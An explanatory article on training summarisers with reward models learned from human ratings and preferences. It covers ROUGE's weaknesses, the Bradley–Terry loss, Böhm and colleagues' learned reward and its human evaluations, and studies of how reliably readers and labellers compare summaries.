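# Reward learning from human preferences for single- and multi-document summarisation

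## What is a reward model, and how can it train a summariser?

Reward learning from human preferences is a way of training a program on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks such as summarisation, for which nobody can write down a formula for good output. People read summaries and either score them or pick the better of two. Researchers then fit a function, the reward model, which takes a source text and a summary of it and returns a single number, higher for summaries that people are likely to prefer. Finally, the summariser learns to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly. Training is practical because the reward model can score any number of drafts without a person reading them. The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and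 optimal control. Developers now use it to train general-purpose language models.

### One document or several

In single-document summarisation, the source is one text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Reddit post whose writer has a first date the next day, plans to cycle to the beach, and asks at some length for advice. One of the paper's models summarised the post in three short sentences and a thank-you, starting "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach."

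Multi-document summarisation starts from a cluster, which is a set of texts on the same topic. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) uses a cluster of news reports on the removal of Checkpoint Charlie, the Allied border crossing at the Berlin Wall. In one summary from the paper's system, the checkpoint "was closed with an elaborate ceremony" in the opening sentence but "was to be hauled away Friday" two sentences later. The sentences presumably came from articles written on different days, so the summary presents the same event as both past and still to come.

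This repetition is normal in a cluster, and a system that picks important sentences one at a time will tend to pick the same fact repeatedly. The repeats are also useful evidence. *Learning Document-Level Semantic Properties from Free-Text Annotations* (2014) notes that builders of multi-document systems commonly assume a fact is important if many sources repeat it. So the summariser has to count the repeats but include the fact only once.

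Sources can also contradict one another. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, sorted the contents of about 22,000 pairs of texts from news, political writing and peer reviews. In their scheme, "The bill passed the Senate with bipartisan support" overlaps with "The Senate approved the bill with votes from both parties". A statement that a policy would reduce household costs conflicts with one that it could raise them for some households. The average pair had about eight overlaps, two conflicts and nearly forty clauses with no counterpart in the other text. They dropped pairs without any overlap or any conflict, so two ordinary articles will probably conflict less. The best of the 14 openly available models they tested scored only 61% on overlap and 49% on conflict, on a measure that counts both missed and false finds. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful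 Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, report that summarisers built on large language models often smooth over disagreement and give majority opinions too much weight.

A multi-document summariser also has to leave out most of its input. The standard news clusters contain about ten articles each and average 265 to 378 sentences, depending on the collection. The summary is limited to 100 words, or four sentences of 25 words. *Multi-document Summarization via Deep Learning Techniques* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds that multi-document systems have had less training data than single-document ones, despite having more possible summaries to search. Joining the articles end to end turns the task into single-document summarisation, but the model then has to handle a very long input.

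For either task, the summary can be extractive or abstractive. An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. The Checkpoint Charlie summary is extractive, and it ends with the fragment "U.S. Army Sgt.", probably because the software mistook the abbreviation's full stop for the end of a sentence. An abstractive summary, like the one of the Reddit post, uses new wording. It can merge two overlapping sentences into one, but it risks stating something that no source supports. Some systems extract sentences and then rewrite them.

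### Reference summaries and ROUGE

Before learned rewards, the usual yardstick was a reference summary: a summary that a person has written and that serves as the model answer. Comparing outputs with it by hand is slow. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), put even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one year's research competition at over 3,000 hours of work, and offered an automatic score in its place. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the references. For sequences of N words, its recall version is

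ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences in the references that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all N-word sequences in the references)

One of Lin's sentences, "police killed the gunman", can serve as the reference for the summary "police kill the gunman". ROUGE-1 counts single words (N = 1). Three of the four reference words ("police", "the" and "gunman") occur in the summary, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The summary "the gunman kill police" matches the same three words and also scores 0.75, although its meaning is reversed. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, gives both summaries 1/3 because each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of matching words in the same order, with gaps allowed, and gives the first summary 0.75 and the second 0.5.

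ROUGE can itself be the reward that a summariser learns to increase, and for years it was the usual choice. But it needs a reference summary for every training document, and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) found that ROUGE poorly distinguishes good summaries of an article from mediocre ones.

Most of the experiments on learned rewards draw on three collections:

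- CNN/DailyMail: news articles, each with one reference summary.
- DUC (the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001, 2002 and 2004): clusters of news articles, each with several reference summaries.
- Reddit TL;DR: about three million forum posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote it ("TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read").

### The summariser as a policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error. The program makes a series of choices, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and becomes more likely to make the choices that led to higher rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next choice.

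For extractive summaries, the policy starts with an empty draft. At each step, based on the draft so far, it either adds another sentence from the source or stops. The reward is zero until the policy stops, and then the whole summary is scored. If the draft exceeds the length limit, the attempt ends, in some systems with a negative reward. For abstractive summaries, the policy of Stiennon and colleagues generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its reward is the reward model's score for the complete text, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with.

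The reward comes only once the summary is complete, because an unfinished summary is hard to judge. Its first sentence may be excellent or useless depending on what follows. The policy therefore has to learn about every choice it made from a single number. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych cite earlier experiments in which rewarding unfinished drafts made the results worse. Their own system instead learns to estimate how promising each draft is, and favours sentences that lead to promising drafts.

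What training tries to raise is the expected reward, the average of the rewards weighted by how often the policy produces each summary:

expected reward = sum over all summaries y of (probability of y) × (reward of y)

Suppose a policy produces a summary with reward 1.2 75% of the time and one with reward 0.2 the rest of the time. Its expected reward is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95. Always producing the first summary would raise this to 1.2, but that summary is hard to find among all the others. There are about 200 million ways to choose four sentences from a cluster of 265, and about 4.8 billion if their order matters.

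A general policy learns from many documents and then handles new ones without further training. An input-specific policy learns from scratch for each document or cluster and cannot be reused for the next. Training a general policy takes much more data and time because it has to learn choices that work across all inputs, whereas an input-specific policy has a far smaller space to search. In experiments by Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 3,000 practice summaries for one cluster took about two minutes on an ordinary workstation.

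Their second reason for training per cluster was that importance depends on the topic and the reader. The fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy belongs in a summary about the assassination, but hardly in one about Kennedy's childhood. A reader who has studied the case for years may not need to be told.

Because a new document comes without a reference summary, input-specific policies used to rely on handcrafted reward formulas, which led to poor summaries. A reward model avoids this problem because it needs only the source and the summary. *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) combined the two approaches in a system named RELIS, which learns one reward model from many clusters and uses it to train a separate policy for each new cluster.

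They also proved a bound on how much this can lower the quality of the summaries. They rank all possible summaries of a cluster from worst to best, once by true quality and once by the reward model, and use a summary's rank as its reward. If no summary's two ranks differ by more than ε, and the policy, with enough training, comes within δ of the best expected rank under the reward model, then its expected true rank is at most δ + ε below the best possible. The errors of the two stages therefore add rather than multiply. But ε is the largest error over all possible summaries, so one badly overrated summary is enough to weaken the guarantee. With billions of candidates, even an error of one per cent of the ranking is tens of millions of places.

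### Fitting the reward model

One way to fit the reward model is regression on ratings. People score each summary on a fixed scale, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the average squared difference between its outputs and those scores. If readers give a summary 0.6 on average and the model outputs 0.2, the squared difference for that summary is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

The other way uses preferences, judgements that one of two summaries of the same source is better. A preference contains no score to copy, so the procedure needs a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two summaries, then

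probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the first summary scores 1.2 and the second scores 0.2, the gap is 1. The model then predicts that a person will prefer the first summary with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1 ÷ 1.37, or about 73%, and the second with probability 27%.

The loss for each judgement is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the summary the person chose. Here the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose the first summary, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they chose the second. The losses for other score gaps are as follows.

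| Score gap (first minus second) | Chance that the first is preferred | Loss if the person chose the first | Loss if the person chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The two losses in each row differ by exactly the gap, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. It also produces a larger correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap equals, in size, the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. In the worked example, choosing the first summary widens the gap with a slope of size 0.27, while choosing the second narrows it with a slope of size 0.73. Over thousands of judgements, these corrections produce scores that fit most of the choices.

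The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so a single score has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The loss also never compares summaries of different sources, so when a summary of one article scores higher than a summary of another, that is weak evidence that it is better.

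Ratings can also be turned into preferences. Böhm and colleagues had ratings for five summaries of each article, which make ten pairs. They fitted some reward models to the ratings and others to the preferences derived from them. Pairs with equal ratings add nothing to the preference loss.

The function that computes the score has changed more than the formula. RELIS used a weighted sum of handmade features. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already trained to summarise and added a final layer that outputs one number, a design still in common use. A newer type, the generative reward model, writes a judgement of which text is better and why. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that generative models rank texts much better than scoring models fitted to the same data, but that most of this advantage disappeared when the judgements were converted into scores for reinforcement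 learning. They recovered some of it by comparing a policy's outputs with each other and rewarding each output for the number of others it beat.

Every reward model has to combine many qualities into a single score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this score as, ideally, a weighted sum of separate qualities, but notes that the preference data used to learn the weights record only which text won, not why. The record is the same whether a reader chose a summary for its fluency or because it covered a term they were looking for. If the winning texts in most pairs were also more detailed, training may raise the weight on detail for all sources, even those where detail is unimportant.

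## How did a reward learned from ratings improve single-document news summaries?

In 2019, Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward model to people's ratings of news summaries and used it to train two summarisers, one extractive and one abstractive. Readers rated the resulting summaries higher than those from systems trained to raise ROUGE scores. Gao and colleagues had fitted their RELIS reward model to ROUGE scores that same year, whereas Böhm and colleagues used human ratings directly instead of a metric that approximates them.

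### The ratings

Böhm and colleagues used ratings that Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had collected for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. That paper measured how much human labour an automatic metric can save when researchers evaluate a system, and found a saving of 7 to 13%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles for fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale. For each article, they rated the reference summary and the outputs of four abstractive systems. Böhm and colleagues used 2,500 of these summaries, five for each of 500 articles. They coded the scale as −1, 0 and 1, and treated a summary's average overall rating as its true quality.

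The workers judged language rather than content. Chaganty and colleagues left the choice of content to future work, and they describe showing each worker a summary but do not mention showing the article. A worker who sees only the summary can spot a broken sentence or a repeated phrase, but will usually miss a false statement or an omitted fact.

Workers also disagreed with each other. They had to pass a tutorial and then edit any summary they marked down, which made their ratings more consistent, but the variance between different workers' overall ratings of the same summary still averaged 0.28, equal to the variance between summaries. About half the variance in a single rating is therefore noise. Böhm and colleagues report five workers per summary, and averaging five ratings cuts the noise variance to 0.28 ÷ 5 = 0.056. A perfect predictor of quality would then correlate with the averages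 at about √(0.28 ÷ 0.336) ≈ 0.91. Chaganty and colleagues mention only two or three workers per item, which would lower this ceiling to between 0.82 and 0.87.

### How well does ROUGE predict the ratings?

Before building a reward model, Böhm and colleagues tested twelve existing metrics against the ratings. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). The four versions of ROUGE scored between 0.26 and 0.29. The best metric, which compared numerical encodings of the summary and the reference, reached only 0.33.

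They also checked how often a metric picked out the best summaries. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE marked as good, only 39 to 41% were good, and no metric exceeded 44%. Barring ties, at most two of the five summaries can be good, so random marking would be right at most 40% of the time.

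ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems than at scoring single summaries. Averaging over many articles makes its rankings fairly reliable, because errors on single summaries tend to cancel out. This doesn't help a policy in training, because its reward is the score of one summary at a time.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) had already tested the effect of training a policy on ROUGE in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained one summariser to imitate reference summaries, one to raise ROUGE-L, and one to do both. Five people then rated each system's summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 10.

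| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Raising ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system with the highest ROUGE-1 score wrote the least readable summaries. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It still had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the other two systems' summaries of the same article. Fragments like these barely lower a ROUGE score as long as their words occur in the reference. Optimising ROUGE made summaries less readable when it was the only objective, but the mixed training in the third row raised both ROUGE and the human ratings.

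Other studies also suggest that ROUGE is a poor measure of summary quality. Chaganty and colleagues note that developers in the DUC competitions tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, while human evaluations hardly improved. Kryscinski and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, had people rate news summaries on four qualities and found mostly weak correlations with ROUGE. Scialom and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite!*, argue that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test probably amplifies its flaws. Stiennon and colleagues later found that ROUGE agreed with human choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models that imitated references, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their better models.

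However, ROUGE's reliability depends heavily on the reference summaries. The single reference for each CNN/DailyMail article is often not very good, and the people who judged summaries for Stiennon and colleagues preferred the article's first three sentences to it. ROUGE looks far stronger with four references per topic. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) compared it with human scores on two collections of multi-document news summaries and found Spearman correlations of 0.63 to 0.69. The human scores measured coverage of important content, which word overlap should capture better than it captures fluency.

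Good references can make word overlap a workable reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, on pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five references written by AI models, BLEU matched the users' choices 74% of the time, against 77 to 78% for two strong reward models and 65% for always choosing the longer answer. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 61%. They then trained three language models with BLEU as the reward. Across four benchmarks, these models scored within about two and a half points of those trained with a reward model, and in one case slightly higher. The tests used chat instructions rather than summaries, but the results suggest that part of ROUGE's failure on CNN/DailyMail was due to the references.

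### The reward model

Böhm and colleagues' best reward model uses BERT, a language model that converts text into an encoding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They encoded the article and the summary separately, joined the two lists end to end, and fed the result to a small neural network with one hidden layer, which outputs the reward. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, so they split longer articles into overlapping windows. They trained only the small network because they judged that retraining BERT was not worthwhile with so few summaries, and the windows meant it would take a lot of computation.

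The network was trained both by regression on the average ratings and with the preference loss on pairs derived from those ratings. Workers never chose between two summaries, so the experiment cannot show whether people compare summaries more reliably than they rate them.

In each of five rounds, they held back a different fifth of the data for testing. The figures below are averages over the rounds, with two of the existing metrics for comparison.

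| Method | Needs a reference? | Spearman correlation | Marked good and were good | Good summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| Similarity of BERT encodings to the reference | Yes | 0.312 | 44.0% | 48.4% |
| Similarity and redundancy, best version | No | 0.396 | 49.9% | 54.9% |
| BERT and small network, regression | No | 0.487 | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| BERT and small network, preference loss | No | 0.505 | 55.6% | 60.8% |

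The preference loss did slightly better than regression, probably because it trains the model directly on the order of the summaries. The choice of encoder mattered far more. With the same loss and a similar small network, two older ways of encoding text reached only 0.318 and 0.354.

The similarity-and-redundancy design in the third row had a more readable formula. It encodes every sentence and measures how alike two sentences are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when their encodings point in the same direction. Then

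reward = 0.85 × (average similarity between summary sentences and article sentences) − 0.15 × (average squared similarity between pairs of summary sentences)

The first term is meant to reward informative sentences and the second to penalise repetition. Suppose a summary has three sentences and each pair has a similarity of 0.5. The average squared similarity is 0.25, so the penalty is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. If a copy of the first sentence replaces the third, the squared similarities become 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which average 0.5, and the penalty rises to 0.075. A rise of only 0.044 in average similarity to the article would offset this increase, so a policy could increase its reward by repeating a sentence that resembles much of the article. The formula also has no term for grammar, although the workers were rating language.

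The winning model still made many errors. About 44% of the summaries it marked as good were not, and it missed nearly 40% of the good ones. Its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the ratings was 0.53, well below the maximum that noise in the ratings allows. But the model was clearly better than any of the existing metrics, and it needed no reference summary.

### Training an extractive summariser

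The first summariser was NeuralTD, which Gao and colleagues had developed for their interactive multi-document system. It trains an input-specific policy for every article.

At its centre is a value function, V, a neural network that estimates how promising a draft is. For each sentence that could come next, the program computes V for the draft with that sentence added. It then picks a sentence at random, with probabilities from the softmax formula:

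probability of sentence s = exp(V(draft with s)) ÷ (sum of exp(V(draft with s′)) over all available sentences s′)

If three sentences would lead to drafts with values 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the program chooses the sentences with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. It usually adds the sentence that leads to the highest-valued draft but sometimes tries another, which lets it find combinations that V underrates.

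The program trains V on complete summaries, splitting each into successive drafts: its first sentence, its first two sentences, and so on. The target for the complete summary is its reward, and the target for each shorter draft is the current value of the next one. Training reduces the squared difference between V and these targets. If a three-sentence summary has a high reward, its value rises first, then the value of its two-sentence draft, and later the value of its first sentence. This method, called temporal-difference learning, lets the program choose between unfinished drafts even though the reward model scores only finished ones. It also needs just one network however many sentences the article has, whereas Q-learning, a common alternative, would have needed a separate estimate for every sentence the program could add.

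Böhm and colleagues replaced the original reward with their learned one and added a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences included in the summary, because news articles usually put the main facts there. They set the bonus by hand after reading summaries from a pilot study that tried values between 0.1 and 0.9.

The bonus was sizeable. If it was added to the preference-trained model's raw score, the 0.5 for each lead sentence equals the score gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring summary 62% of the time. Taking all three lead sentences earns 1.5, which corresponds to 82%.

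### Training an abstractive summariser

The second summariser, ExtAbsRL, comes from *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018). One neural network, the extractor, selects sentences from the article, and another, the abstractor, shortens and rephrases each one. Unlike NeuralTD, ExtAbsRL learns a general policy.

Chen and Bansal first trained the extractor and abstractor separately. For each sentence of a reference summary, they found the article sentence with the highest ROUGE-L overlap. The extractor learned to select these sentences, and the abstractor learned to rewrite them as the matching reference sentences. Reinforcement learning then improved the extractor. After each selection, the abstractor rewrote the sentence, and the extractor received as its reward the ROUGE-L score between the rewritten sentence and the matching reference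 sentence. When it stopped selecting sentences, it received the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. It received no reward for sentences beyond the number in the reference.

Chen and Bansal kept the abstractor fixed during this stage to avoid a problem in the work of Paulus and colleagues, whose policy chose individual words and could raise ROUGE by writing badly. An extractor that only chooses sentences cannot damage their grammar. In early trials, Chen and Bansal also trained the abstractor on the reward, but overall ROUGE did not improve, probably because the reward scored each sentence separately and so did not penalise repetition between sentences.

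Böhm and colleagues kept this arrangement but changed the reward. After each selection, the extractor received the learned reward for the summary with the new sentence minus the learned reward for the summary without it. Over a whole summary, these differences add up to the final score minus the score of the empty draft. The extractor also received the learned reward for the complete summary at the end. Rewarding each selection required the reward model to score unfinished summaries, which NeuralTD avoids on the assumption that such scores are unreliable.

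The new reward therefore affected which sentences the system chose but not how it rewrote them. The system still depended on reference summaries, because the abstractor had learned from them and Böhm and colleagues stopped each summary once it reached 1.2 times the length of the reference. NeuralTD more closely matches their claim that 2,500 rated summaries could replace the 287,000 pairs of articles and references that other systems needed.

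### What readers preferred

For the extractive test, Böhm and colleagues drew 30 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set and asked five people to rate three summaries of each article from 1 to 3, considering whether the summary was concise and contained the most important information. The summaries came from NeuralTD with the learned reward, from Refresh, an extractive system that learned from ROUGE, and from a version of ExtAbsRL without the rewriting step.

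| System | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Articles on which it was rated best |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD with learned reward | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| ExtAbsRL without rewriting | 41.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because of ties. Human ratings rank the systems in the reverse order of ROUGE. Length may be part of the reason. ExtAbsRL summaries averaged 94.5 tokens, against 83.4 for Refresh and 85.6 for NeuralTD, and Böhm and colleagues cite evidence that longer summaries in this range get higher ROUGE scores. Four of the 30 ExtAbsRL summaries repeated themselves, and their average human rating was only 1.2. Neither of the other systems produced a summary with two identical sentences. But the comparison was a little unfair to ExtAbsRL, because its extractor had learned to choose sentences for an abstractor that would then shorten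 them.

The abstractive test was a cleaner comparison, since both versions of ExtAbsRL used the same abstractor and differed mainly in the reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles, this time also considering grammar and faithfulness. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE-L. The learned-reward version was rated higher on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%, with ties on the rest. Six summaries from the ROUGE version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned-reward version.

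In the same comparison, ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2 and ROUGE-L from 38.5 to 37.5. This does not contradict the higher ratings, because ROUGE measures how closely a summary's wording matches one person's summary of the article, and a reader may like another choice of facts or words just as much. The original version had also trained on ROUGE, so it had learned to score well on it. ROUGE's correlation with the ratings was below 0.3, so a drop of one or two points is weak evidence about what readers will think.

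The abstractive summaries had lower ratings than the extractive ones, although the two tests used different articles and instructions. Böhm and colleagues attributed this partly to repetition and partly to factual errors. In one article, the boxer Floyd Mayweather had been nearly two hours late for a workout, and his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, promised to be punctual, but the summary stated that "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight". The mistake arose in the rewriting, which the reward never influenced, so a better choice of sentences could not have prevented it. Workers also cannot see this kind of mistake without the article, so their ratings held little information for detecting it. Later researchers have designed rewards specifically to address factual errors.

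### How much did the learned reward contribute?

The samples were small. On 20 articles, 75% means 15 wins, and a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 53% to 89%. The learned reward probably helped, but how much is uncertain. Böhm and colleagues report that both improvements in average rating were statistically significant (p = 0.0088 against Refresh and p = 0.0057 in the abstractive test), but such tests don't measure whether three or five invited raters share the tastes of other readers.

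The lead bonus is a bigger problem for the extractive result. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison with the references suggests that the first three sentences of a news article already make a strong summary, so a policy that mostly collected the bonus might have done well with almost any reward model. The human evaluation included neither the first three sentences on their own nor NeuralTD without the bonus, so it does not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the learned reward. It also compared different summarisers, each with its own reward, so some of the gap could come from NeuralTD itself. The abstractive test had no lead bonus, so it is better evidence for the learned reward.

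The reward model's results on multi-document summaries also cast doubt on how much it learned about content. Gao, Zhao and Eger tested it on summaries that people had scored only for how much important content they covered. Its Spearman correlations with those scores were −0.001 on one collection and 0.043 on the other, while comparing word frequencies in the summary and its sources gave 0.33 and 0.39. Gao and colleagues blame the change of task, since the model was trained only on summaries of single articles. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to score language quality from its ratings, and such a score need not predict coverage. Both explanations may be true, and this test cannot distinguish between them.

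If the second explanation is right, the improvements in the human evaluations came mostly from better language and less repetition, while the lead bonus guided NeuralTD's choice of content. The drop from six redundant summaries to two fits this explanation. Chaganty and colleagues also warn that learned metrics often generalise poorly to systems outside their training data. Apart from the references, this reward model was trained only on abstractive summaries, yet NeuralTD used it to score sentences copied from the article.

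Böhm and colleagues used only the overall rating, although the workers had also rated fluency and redundancy. A single rating is simpler and lets people decide how much each quality matters, but using it alone discarded the redundancy ratings, which were the most reliable. For redundancy, the disagreement between workers was 0.61 times the variance between summaries, against 1.00 for the overall rating and 1.23 for fluency. A separate reward for avoiding repetition would therefore have had a clearer signal to learn from. With separate rewards, the developers could also have seen which quality had improved, instead of inferring it from a count of redundant summaries.

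### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Böhm and colleagues trained their model on ratings that other researchers had gathered to study metrics, compared it with metrics, and then used it as a reward. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that research on metrics and research on reward models now draw on each other too rarely. Researchers use metrics to evaluate systems and reward models to train them, but both are meant to predict human judgements, and both can reward irrelevant features such as length. Gehrmann therefore sees the two research communities as largely working on the same problem and repeating each other's mistakes.

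Gehrmann supports this with the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to another, while nearly 40% of citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models. The method is crude because it assigns a cited paper to a field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in its title or abstract. It probably misses some links and counts some that don't exist, but the gap is large.

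Two small experiments illustrate the harm that the separation may do. In the first, Gehrmann tested a 2022 translation metric on the difficult half of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher. The metric has 550 million parameters, far fewer than the large language models it was compared with. It was the most accurate for translations from English into Chinese (86%, against 80% for GPT-4o) and came within a point of the best for English into German, but it did worse on translations into English. The second experiment tested how well models judge whether a summary's content is attributable to the source article. A model trained specifically for this judgement correlated with human answers at 0.59, while the best of several general language models, GPT-5 among them, reached 0.50. The specialised model had the advantage of training on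 data from the same collection, so the result does not show that specialised metrics are better everywhere, but it suggests that developers of reward models should try them first.

Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and if one model served as both reward and test, the test would miss any errors the policy had learned to exploit. Böhm and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a metric should correctly rank summaries of every quality, type and genre, whereas a reward can specialise in one task and mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the rest. They claimed only to have built a reward, and they tested it by asking people to rate the summaries it had helped produce.

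## How reliably can people say which of two summaries is better?

People nearly always pick the better summary when it is much better. When two summaries are close in quality, even researchers who designed the task agree with each other only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of news summaries were also noisy. Researchers often assume that comparing two things is easier than scoring them. It was unclear whether this held for summaries when Gao and colleagues began their work on interactive summarisation, so they ran a small study.

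### A study with twelve readers

The participants were 12 native or fluent English speakers from the researchers' university. The summaries covered news from two DUC clusters, one about Clarence Thomas's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The events were years old, so participants first read two 200-word summaries as background. They then chose, from each of ten pairs of summaries, the one with more important information. In five other summaries they marked every important bigram (two adjacent words), as users of an earlier interactive system had been asked to do.

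Participants took 43 seconds on average to compare two summaries and 102 seconds to mark word pairs in one. They rated comparing 3.8 out of 5 for usability and marking 2.4. Comparing was clearly more pleasant, but it may not be more efficient. Participants marked 7.2 word pairs per summary, or one every 14 seconds, so they could have marked three in the time of one comparison. A marked word pair also shows what the reader considers important, while a comparison shows only which summary they prefer.

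Nobody in this study rated summaries on a scale, so it doesn't show whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried both in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They first asked paid labellers to rate summaries from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's output changed during training. The team switched to asking which of four summaries was best. However, Gao and colleagues cite a translation study in which people agreed about equally well on ratings and preferences. Comparisons are easier to collect and check, but the evidence that they are more consistent is weak.

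### Wider gaps, fewer errors

Gao and colleagues expected people to make fewer errors when the difference in quality was larger. To test this they needed a number for each summary's quality, and they computed it from ROUGE:

quality = (10 ÷ 3) × (ROUGE-1 ÷ 0.47 + ROUGE-2 ÷ 0.22 + ROUGE-SU4 ÷ 0.18)

ROUGE-SU4 counts single words and pairs of words that may have up to four other words between them. The divisors are estimates of the highest scores a summary could reach, so quality runs from 0 to about 10. Of the ten pairs, four had a quality gap of about 1, three of about 3, two of about 5 and one of about 7. The wider the gap, the more often participants chose the summary with the higher quality score. This formula fitted their answers well:

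probability that a reader prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(quality of A − quality of B) ÷ m))

The model of people's answers is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two summaries' scores divided by m, where a larger m means noisier answers. The best fit was m = 2.14.

The paper prints two of the pairs, both about Thomas. In the first, the summaries have qualities of 5.02 and 3.99, a gap of 1.03. Dividing by 2.14 gives 0.48, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.48)) is about 0.62, so the formula predicts that 62% of readers will choose the better summary. Seven of the 12 participants (58%) did. In the second pair, the qualities are 6.52 and 1.46, a gap of 5.06. Dividing by 2.14 gives 2.36, for a prediction of 91%. All 12 participants chose the better summary over the other, which consisted largely of radio and television schedules for the Senate hearings.

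Because "quality" here means a ROUGE score, the noise in the formula includes ROUGE's errors as well as the readers'. A participant who noticed something that ROUGE missed would count as unreliable. In a later test with seven readers, 57% preferred summaries whose quality scores were lower by 0.75 on average, whereas the formula had predicted 43%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between ROUGE and real judgements, although the difference is only one reader. ROUGE is more dependable here than on CNN/DailyMail, because DUC has several references per cluster. The curve is based on only 120 answers, 12 of them at the widest gap.

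### Labellers and researchers

Training a general reward model takes tens of thousands of comparisons, so Ziegler and colleagues hired labellers through the company Scale AI. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which is suspiciously high for a model that mostly copied whole sentences. They even preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its reference summary 97% of the time.

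Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something different from the quality the researchers had in mind. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no guidance on copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check, so a labeller who mainly looked for copying could work fast. The researchers also trained the model on labellers' answers almost as soon as they arrived, so the model might already have learned from a poor labeller's choices by the time the researchers identified that person.

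On Reddit posts, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time. Two labellers agreed 46% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller agreed 38% of the time. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which would happen if they shared a shortcut for judging summaries, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure the difference is real. The 38% figure also conflicts with the paper's main text, which gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labellers.

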